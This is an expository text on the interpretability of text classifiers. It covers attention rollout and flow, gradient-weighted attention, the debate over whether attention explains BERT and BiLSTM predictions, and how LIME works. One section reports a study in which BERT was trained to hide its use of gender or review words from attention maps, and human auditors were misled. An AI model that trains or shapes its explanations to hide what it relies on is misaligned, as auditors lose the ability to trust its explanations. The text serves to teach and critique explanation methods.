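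Averaging can also hide a specialised head. If one head gives "chicago" a weight of 0.60 and the other 11 give it 0, the average is 0.05. Taking the highest weight over the 12 heads would keep the 0.60, but it would also keep high weights from heads that have no effect on the prediction, and the results would no longer add up to 1. Lai, Cai and Tan tried both methods, and the words chosen by averaging were slightly more similar to the linear SVM's. This is a weak reason to prefer averaging, because BERT need not use the same words as an SVM.

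Results from Kovaleva and colleagues give some support for using the final layer. On six of their seven tasks, training BERT for the task changed attention most in the last two layers, which suggests that these layers hold much of what BERT learned about the task. The final layer is also the only one whose [CLS] row leads directly to the classification layer.

The drawback of using the last layer is that the tokens have already exchanged information 11 times. The final weight for "chicago" belongs to a position in the text, and the vector at that position may depend as much on the neighbouring words as on "chicago" itself. Colouring the word attributes all of that weight to it. In the first layer the vectors still represent single tokens, but a weight there doesn't show what later layers do with the information.

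Final-layer attention may also be too even to rank words well. Clark and colleagues measured how widely [CLS] spreads its attention in BERT's last layer before fine-tuning, and found an entropy of 3.89, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens. When many weights are nearly equal, tiny differences determine which ten words are highlighted.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow the mixing back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and correcting for the residual connection, through which a token keeps its old vector. If W is a layer's table of attention weights and I is a table in which every token puts a weight of 1 on itself, the corrected table is

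A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The first method, attention rollout, treats each weight in A as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to the final [CLS] and adds up the products. Multiplying the tables of all the layers together gives this sum.

Imagine a network with two layers and three tokens. These are the rows of A that matter, with invented weights and with tiny ones rounded to zero:

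| Token receiving information | From [CLS] | From "chicago" | From "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "chicago", layer 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "lovely", layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [CLS], layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before the correction, the last row was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the [CLS] recipe would give "chicago" three times the weight of "lovely". Rollout reverses the order:

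lovely = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.40

chicago = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.24

"Lovely" gains because much of what [CLS] takes from the "chicago" position in layer 2 came from "lovely" in layer 1, and because [CLS] had already drawn on "lovely" directly.

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the largest total flow between it and the final [CLS]. Here "lovely" gets 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 and "chicago" gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4. Flow is far slower to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

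They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For each token, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also computed gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's vector. Then they checked how well each attention method ranked the tokens in the same order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They repeated the gradient comparison on a DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. These are the average correlations for the final layer:

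| Method | Verbs, replaced tokens | Verbs, gradients | Film reviews, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on verbs is large, though raw attention in the first layer did almost as well (0.69). On film reviews, the task most like detecting fake hotel reviews, all three methods were close to useless by this measure. That test used only 100 texts and no replaced tokens, so the poor result may reflect the gradients as much as the attention. Researchers disagree more widely about whether attention explains predictions at all, but these results give little reason to expect rollout to make highlights useful on hotel reviews.

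Rollout also leaves out much of the network, including the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it assumes that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout scores as describing how attention spreads information under these assumptions, not what happens to the vectors themselves. Rollout also can't give a word a negative score, because it only multiplies and adds numbers that are never negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout on image classifiers, notes that the scores don't depend on which class the model predicts.

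### What the weights multiply

An attention weight is only half of a product. The head multiplies it by a value vector, and a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector, after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it:

score of token j = ‖α_j f(x_j)‖

Here α_j is the attention weight, x_j is the token's vector before the layer, and f(x_j) is the transformed vector. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, scoring tokens this way reduces the special tokens' share. This fits the idea that attention to [SEP] has little effect.

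Like attention weights, lengths are never negative, so this correction leaves the highlights unsigned. Giving them a sign requires information about the class. The gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight can provide this, since it measures how much the score would change if that weight increased slightly. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a value that can be positive or negative.

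The next table compares the three kinds of score for one head with invented numbers. For simplicity, the head's output goes straight to the classification layer, and a positive gradient favours "genuine":

| Token | Attention | Vector length | Attention × length | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| chicago | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | −1.80 | −0.27 |
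| lovely | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| . | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Attention alone ranks [SEP] far above the other tokens and does not distinguish "chicago" from "lovely". Including the vector lengths moves "chicago" to the top. The gradients show that "chicago" counts towards deceptive and "lovely" towards genuine. They also lower the score of "lovely" relative to "chicago", because most of the vector for "lovely" points in a direction that the classification layer ignores. Reversing the signs in that layer would reverse the signs in the last two columns and leave the other three unchanged.

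In this simplified network, attention times gradient is exactly the token's contribution to the score, like w_j x_j in a linear classifier. In BERT it is only an approximation, because the residual connection, the feed-forward network and any later layers come between the head and the score, and the gradient holds only for small changes. The gradient also describes the effect of changing one attention weight alone, which softmax doesn't allow, since one weight in a row cannot rise unless others fall.

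Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting attention weights with gradients as a next step, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* mentions a later method that combines attention gradients with a technique for passing the output score backwards through the network. If such a method sets negative products to zero, it still depends on the class but no longer shows which words count against that class. The attention highlights that Lai and colleagues showed to readers used the plain average of the final layer's heads, without any of these adjustments.

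## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A reader who sees "chicago" in the darkest blue will probably assume that BERT chose its class largely because of that word. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known challenge to this assumption, and it set off a dispute over what attention weights show.

Most early tests used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a simpler network than BERT. It processes a text one token at a time in both directions and keeps a running summary, so each token's vector can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gives each token a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a classification layer turns the sum into a class. Attention weights are more likely to explain the prediction in this design than in BERT, because information from the text reaches the classification layer only through this weighted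 sum.

Jain and Wallace argue that if attention explains predictions, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the output.

### Agreement with other importance scores

For the first requirement, they compared attention with two other scores. A word's leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is removed from the text. Its gradient score is the size of the output's gradient for that word, with the attention weights held fixed. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's tau:

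τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The values are averages for one class in each of six datasets, and the other class gave values within 0.1 of these. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Texts | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
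| Sentences from film reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts on baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings order about 69 of every 100 pairs of words the same way, compared with 50 expected by chance. This agreement is too weak to treat one ranking as a substitute for the other, and in the sports posts there is almost no agreement beyond chance.

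The last column comes from a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so a word's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. Attention agrees with gradients much better in this network. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement in the other columns, because its attention weights apply to vectors that may reflect the whole text, while a heatmap shows the weights as scores for single words.

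Low correlations could also come from unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. A film review of 179 tokens contains many such words. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two usually agree with each other much better than either does with attention. They concede that attention might still agree with the other scores on the top few words, which are the only ones a program highlights.

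### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's second requirement is that moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The median change in the output was 0.006.

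They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For this review, they found weights that put the attention on "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the prediction. For many texts across the datasets, they found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. The exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, where moving the attention did change the output, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the disease.

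A little algebra shows how such different weights can be interchangeable. In a network with one attention layer and two classes, the score before the final conversion to a probability is

score = b + Σ α_j s_j

where α_j is token j's attention weight and s_j is the score that the classification layer would give to token j's vector by itself. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum is an average of the s_j. Suppose a BiLSTM has spread the same negative verdict over a whole review, so that b is 0 and every s_j lies between −4.7 and −4.5. Any weights at all then give a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. The attention could be on "waste", "was" or a comma, and the output would be practically the same.

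### Removing weights until the class changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the tokens' vectors by their effect on the output, regardless of how those vectors were computed. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the classification layer again. Their networks sorted questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews.

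Serrano and Smith (2019) began with networks that apply attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They removed one sentence's attention weight at a time. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one did. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be almost equal. But the effects were often small, even when the weights differed by 0.4. Neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset.

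The formula above also gives the effect of removing a weight. If S is the weighted average of the s_j, then removing token j and rescaling lowers the score by

α_j (s_j − S) / (1 − α_j)

So the effect depends on the weight and on how far the token's own score differs from the average. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* is a mathematical treatment of how attention relates to post-hoc methods, but three tokens with invented numbers are enough to show why a weight and an effect can disagree:

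| Token | Attention weight | Own score | Drop in the total score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.51 |
| superb | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.33 |

The total score is 2.0. "Film" has six times the weight of "superb" but less than half the effect. Removing "slow" raises the score because the word was lowering the average.

In their main test, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and with ranking by attention multiplied by that gradient. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every network whose vectors included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention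 in at least 1.6 times as many texts as those where attention needed fewer. The invented example suggests one reason. In the attention ranking, "slow" is the second word removed, and removing it strengthens the prediction, while the gradient ranking starts with "superb".

None of the rankings gave short explanations for the networks that attend directly to hundreds of words. With a recurrent encoder like the BiLSTM, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words, including many with tiny weights, before the class changed. Highlighting ten words would have left out many of the words that kept the class from changing.

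### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but object to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights directly and separately for each text. With 179 weights to adjust and a single output to preserve, they could be expected to find alternatives, but no one had shown that a network could produce those weights itself.

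Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on BiLSTMs. One fixes the attention weights to be equal for every token and trains the rest of the network as usual. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on sports posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter set these two tasks aside as poor evidence about attention, since they hardly need it. F1 fell further on whole film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes records (0.775 to 0.706). The news result is still a warning for people who read highlights, because a program would colour words in the news articles in the same way.

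Another test measures how much attention weights vary without deliberate manipulation, using eight copies of each network trained from different random starting values. The copies attended to much the same words in sentences from film reviews, but their weights differed considerably on records of patients without diabetes. A large difference between the original and adversarial weights therefore means less for those records.

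They also built adversaries that are complete networks. Each one learns to match the original's outputs while moving its attention away from the original's:

loss = difference in output − λ × difference in attention

One set of parameters now has to work for every text, and it often can. On whole film reviews, one adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, with an average attention difference of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but less easily than the text-by-text search had suggested.

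Their last test transfers the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. It got these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
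| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than the weights the simple network learned itself. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The anaemia data are the exception, perhaps because a few words in them are so informative that the adversary could not shift its weights far from those words.

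These results show that a BiLSTM's attention is not arbitrary just because other weights would give the same output, since ordinary training finds weights that contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the transfer test measures only whether a word is useful for the task, not whether this particular network relied on it. The weak correlations still stand, and so does a narrower version of the adversarial result, since two complete networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

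### Hiding words from the attention map

An adversary that merely attends to different words may produce odd highlights that nobody believes. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, gave their models a more practical goal, which was to use certain words while keeping attention away from them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

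penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the share of attention on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.61 when m is 0.80 and 0.01 when m is 0.01.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a strong cue, and then forbade attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". In another task, they appended an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade attention to the entire review. They tested BERT as well as simpler networks. To stop it from smuggling information between tokens, they blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so that only [CLS] could draw on both. These are BERT's results, with attention from [CLS] averaged over the heads:

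| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary BERT: accuracy, attention on them | BERT trained to hide: accuracy, attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of the person described | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of the film review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, under 0.001% |

In the third row, BERT classified nine in ten film reviews correctly although its reported attention to them was practically zero. It must have used the reviews, because the Wikipedia sentences contain no clue to the sentiment.

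Pruthi and colleagues found that a BiLSTM, one of their simpler networks, can copy information from a forbidden word into its neighbours' vectors before the attention layer. When they zeroed its attention to gendered pronouns, it still identified the person's gender in over 99% of biographies. A network that doesn't mix information between words fell to about 50% accuracy in the same test. It had compensated for the small weights by making the forbidden words' vectors longer.

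The resulting highlights can mislead people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies for each kind of attention and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although the network relied on gender just as before. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

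The experiment had only three readers, and it gives no evidence that ordinary training hides words in this way. The risk is greatest for an auditor who receives attention maps from a company with something to hide. Still, the experiment shows that low attention to a word doesn't prove the model ignored it, even when the model was trained normally, and this rules out a common use of attention maps.

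### Whether the output determines the weights

For long texts, there is also a mathematical reason why different weights can have the same effect. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if only one set of them could produce a head's output.

In a head whose value vectors each contain a single number, a text of three tokens might have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 then give an output of 2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same output, although the token with the largest weight in the first set has the smallest in the second. The three weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for the output and one requiring them to add up to 1, so one weight is free to vary.

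BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers each, which gives 64 equations, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 gives one more. A hotel review of 164 tokens has 164 weights in each row, so at least 99 of them can vary without changing the head's output, as long as none becomes negative. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in this argument. A head can't produce every possible set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys that also have only 64 numbers each. This makes the weights more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, though Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that they are still not always unique.

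A program can read BERT's attention weights directly, but part of the difference between a dark word and a pale one may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting that part and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, roughly 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. On Wikipedia passages, effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens and diverged as the passages got longer. The large share of raw attention on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that attention to [SEP] does nothing.

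### What carries over to BERT

The results for BiLSTMs may not hold for BERT, but they show when attention is most informative. Serrano and Smith varied how much context each word's vector could contain. When it contained only a few neighbouring words, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. When it contained no context, the number fell further, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. These results and those from Jain and Wallace's separate-word network show that attention is a reasonable importance score when each vector represents one word.

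By BERT's last layer, the vector at a token's position reflects much more than that token. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in pretrained BERT, on pairs of sentences averaging 58 tokens in total. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

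If [CLS] attends strongly to the position of "chicago", most of what it receives may come from other words. The highlight still has some meaning, however. An even split among 58 tokens would give each only 1.7%, and the other words' contribution comes mostly from nearby ones. Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors.

A second difference is that BERT has residual connections. In a BiLSTM with one attention layer, all the evidence reaches the classifier through the attention weights. In BERT, the [CLS] vector may already contain the decisive evidence by layer 8, and the residual connections may carry it forward whatever [CLS] attends to in layer 12. Highlights from the last layer would then show which words [CLS] attended to after the class was practically determined.

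There are fewer direct tests on transformers, and they give little reason for confidence. On film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema found almost no correlation between DistilBERT's last-layer attention and gradients. Neither this result nor the one from Pruthi and colleagues comes from BERT trained on hotel reviews, so the usefulness of attention in that setting still has to be measured separately.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

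If mixing is the problem, one remedy is to put information about single words back into the attention layer. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, took the idea from bag-of-words models, in which each word has one weight wherever it occurs. Their networks learn a similar number for every word in the vocabulary and multiply it into the weighted sum:

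text vector = Σ α_j × s(word j) × h_j

Here h_j is the token's vector after context has been mixed in, and s(word j) is the new number, which doesn't depend on context. They tried three ways of computing s(word j), using five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. For BERT they added a separate attention layer on top, so their results are for a slightly different model from the one used for the [CLS] highlights.

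To test faithfulness, they deleted the highest-ranked token from the text and measured how often the predicted class changed. When they ranked tokens by attention times gradient, using the simplest version of the new number raised this rate, averaged over encoders and datasets, from 11.7% to 14.0% with one common form of attention and from 8.2% to 11.8% with another. But when they ranked tokens by attention alone, the rate fell from 8.4% to 7.3% with the first form and from 5.4% to 4.3% with the second.

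The method therefore helps only if the highlights also use gradients. This is probably because the new number now carries some of the information about which words are important, so the attention weight alone is less informative than before. The gradient includes the new number, but a plain attention map doesn't. Performance dropped only slightly, with BERT's F1 falling by at most 0.02 in the simplest version. Even the best of these rates is low, although many texts contain so much evidence for their class that no single deletion could change the prediction.

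### What attention weights show

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to use it, treats attention with similar caution. If attention explained these failures, the weights should differ between failures and successes. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Averages over heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads, but the paper's description of attention as a "routing" signal also fits the evidence from classifiers.

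The blue highlights on a hotel review show the positions that [CLS] attended to most in BERT's last layer, averaged over the heads. If "chicago" is the darkest word, its position had a large weight in that one layer, but the word may not have decided the class. To test whether the word mattered, a developer can delete it and run BERT once more.

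## Highlights from LIME, a local surrogate model

Deleting one word at a time and rerunning the classifier can miss important words when any one of them is enough to produce the label. Suppose a classifier labels a review deceptive whenever it contains "chicago" or "husband". If a review contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant, and their effect appears only when both are deleted.

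*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME deletes many words from a text at once, repeats this thousands of times with different words, and fits a linear surrogate model to the classifier's outputs. It needs only those outputs, so it works for a linear SVM, BERT or any other classifier. It is "local" because the surrogate has to imitate the classifier only on shortened versions of one text, which is much easier than imitating it on every possible review.

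In its general form, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's probability for one class, L measures how poorly g approximates f, π gives more weight to samples close to the original text, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear g with at most K words, so Ω is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it.

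### Random deletions

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how LIME's Python package applies this to text. For each sample, the program draws a number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. In "lovely room, lovely view", d is 3, and a sample without "lovely" keeps only "room" and "view".

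By default the program makes 5,000 samples and runs the classifier on each. For every sample it stores the classifier's probability y and a list z, which has a 1 for each distinct word still present and a 0 for each missing one.

On average, a sample is missing half of the text's distinct words, but samples missing nearly all of them are as common as samples missing only a few. For a review with 40 distinct words, only about 125 of the 5,000 samples lack exactly one word, or about three for each word. LIME's scores therefore come mostly from samples that lack many words, and the surrogate model has to estimate each word's separate effect.

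Deleting every occurrence of a word suits a classifier that ignores word order. For classifiers that use word order, such as BERT, the documentation of LIME's Python package describes an option that treats each position separately. With this option, the program replaces a missing word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap, and the same word can get a high score in one sentence and a low one in the next. BERT's training did not use "UNKWORDZ" to mark missing words, so BERT's own mask token would probably be a better placeholder, and the package allows this change.

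With LIME's default settings, punctuation stays in place in every sample, so it cannot get a score. A full stop can therefore appear among attention's top ten highlights but not among LIME's.

### How closeness sets the weights

LIME gives more weight to samples that have lost fewer words. It measures the cosine distance between z and a list of ones, which stands for the whole text. This distance depends only on how many distinct words are missing:

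distance = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

weight = exp(−distance² / 2ν²)

The number ν is the bandwidth, and it sets how quickly the weight falls as words disappear. The default is 0.25, but the package multiplies distances by 100, so the setting in the code is 25. These are the weights at the default and at a narrower bandwidth:

| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight, bandwidth 25 | Weight, bandwidth 10 |
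|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

At the default bandwidth, a sample with half of the words removed still gets half the weight of a nearly complete one. For a review with 40 distinct words, the weighted average sample is missing about 30% of them, so these samples are "local" only in a loose sense.

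The weights also don't depend on which words are missing. A sample without "the" and "a" gets the same weight as one without "not" and "wonderful", although removing the second pair changes the meaning much more.

### Fitting the surrogate

LIME then looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σ π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ β_j²

The first part sums the surrogate's squared errors over the samples, each multiplied by its weight π_i. The second is the L2 penalty also used to train linear classifiers. Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. The package sets λ to 1, which has little effect when there are 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words.

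To get ten highlights, the package fits the surrogate to all the words, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients and fits again using only those. For six words or fewer, it adds words one at a time instead. In the original algorithm, Ribeiro and colleagues picked the words with an L1 penalty and then fitted the coefficients without any penalty, so two papers that both use "LIME" may have run slightly different methods.

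A coefficient of +0.08 for the class "deceptive" means that the presence of the word raises the probability of that class by about 8 percentage points, averaged over the weighted samples. With two classes, the coefficients for the other class are the same numbers with opposite signs. With more than two classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a serious fault in an SVM that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The SVM used a kernel that made it nonlinear, so it had no coefficients for single words. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the SVM classified only 57.3% correctly.

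### LIME on simple classifiers

A linear classifier is a good test of LIME because each word's true contribution is known. If the classifier used plain word counts and LIME queried its score, the surrogate would recover these contributions, shrunk slightly by the penalty.

The usual version of TF-IDF makes the problem harder. It includes length normalisation, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME returns for a linear model on such features, given many samples and a very large bandwidth:

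β_j ≈ 1.36 × coefficient of word j × TF-IDF value of word j

The constant 1.36 comes from the rescaling and would otherwise be 1. It is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula assumes that no single word makes up much of the text's vector, and it leaves out the step that picks the top words. In 100 runs on a text with 29 distinct words, LIME's coefficients closely matched the formula even at the default bandwidth.

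For a linear classifier, LIME ranks words by contribution, whereas the hotel-review studies rank the SVM's own highlights by coefficient. The two sets of highlighted words can differ even though both describe the SVM correctly.

Mardaoui and Garreau also studied small decision trees. One returned 1 if a text contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words large coefficients, with the largest for "food", and gave the other words coefficients near zero. Their analysis shows that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, apart from sampling noise. This is useful for random forests, which average the outputs of many trees.

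Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. It found over 90% on average, for both kinds of model and on both book and DVD reviews. They used 15,000 samples, three times the package's default. A classifier that relies on at most ten words is also the easiest case for a list of ten highlights, and BERT may use many more.

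### "Not bad"

Words in a neural network often change each other's meaning, which a sum of separate effects can't represent. Take the text "not bad" and a classifier with these invented probabilities of "positive". For simplicity, the surrogate gives the four cases equal weight and has no penalty:

| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
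| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

not = (0.4 + 0.8)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = +0.3

bad = (0.1 + 0.8)/2 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0

The highlights would colour "not" as positive and leave "bad" plain, even though deleting "bad" from the full text halves the probability, from 0.8 to 0.4. The weight of "bad" is zero because it averages the effect of adding "bad" to an empty text, which lowers the probability by 0.4, and the effect of adding it after "not", which raises the probability by 0.4.

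The classifier's four outputs fit this formula exactly:

probability = 0.5 − 0.1 (if "not") − 0.4 (if "bad") + 0.8 (if both)

The last term is the interaction between the words. The surrogate has no such term, so it splits the 0.8 evenly and adds 0.4 to each word's own effect. It predicts 0.6 for the original text, while the classifier outputs 0.8.

Deleting single words would have given "not" a score of 0.7 and "bad" a score of 0.4, which better describes why this text counts as positive. For "chicago" and "husband", the surrogate gives the better description. Either word alone triggers the label there, so the output is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both. Deleting one word at a time gives both a score of zero, while the surrogate gives each +0.5. A developer who has both kinds of score can spot interactions by looking for words whose scores differ.

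One remedy is to add columns for pairs of neighbouring words to the surrogate's input. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a variant of LIME that uses logistic regression as its surrogate, does this by default. A column for "not bad" would account for the 0.8 and remove the error. But pairs don't help when the two words are far apart, and they roughly double the number of coefficients to estimate.

### The choice of bandwidth

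Interactions also explain why the bandwidth matters. Suppose "not bad" stands in a long review whose other words have no effect. Using the weights from the formula above, the coefficients for the same classifier become:

| Bandwidth | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| very large | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| 25 | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| 10 | +0.54 | +0.24 |

At a narrow bandwidth, most of the weight goes to samples that still contain both words, so the coefficients move towards +0.7 and +0.4, the effects of deleting each word alone. At a wide bandwidth, samples that contain "bad" without "not" lower the coefficient of "bad". If the classifier gave "bad" alone a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the word's coefficient would be about −0.03 at a very large bandwidth and +0.09 at a bandwidth of 25. Changing only the bandwidth would then change the colour of the word's highlight.

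Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in a real example, where the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 10 and positive above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

A narrow bandwidth isn't always better, because it makes the results vary more from run to run. For a review with 40 distinct words, the weights of 5,000 samples add up to about 2,400 at a bandwidth of 25 and about 1,100 at 10. In the samples that still have much weight at 10, each word is missing only about 15% of the time, which leaves less evidence about how its removal affects the prediction.

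A developer can repeat the explanation at several bandwidths, such as 10, 25 and 50, and see which words keep the same colour. A word that changes sign has no single direction of effect on the prediction for that review, so it is better left unhighlighted. Papers that use LIME should also report the bandwidth, since the highlights depend on it.

### Variation between runs

LIME deletes new random sets of words on each run, so two runs on the same review can highlight different words. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results.

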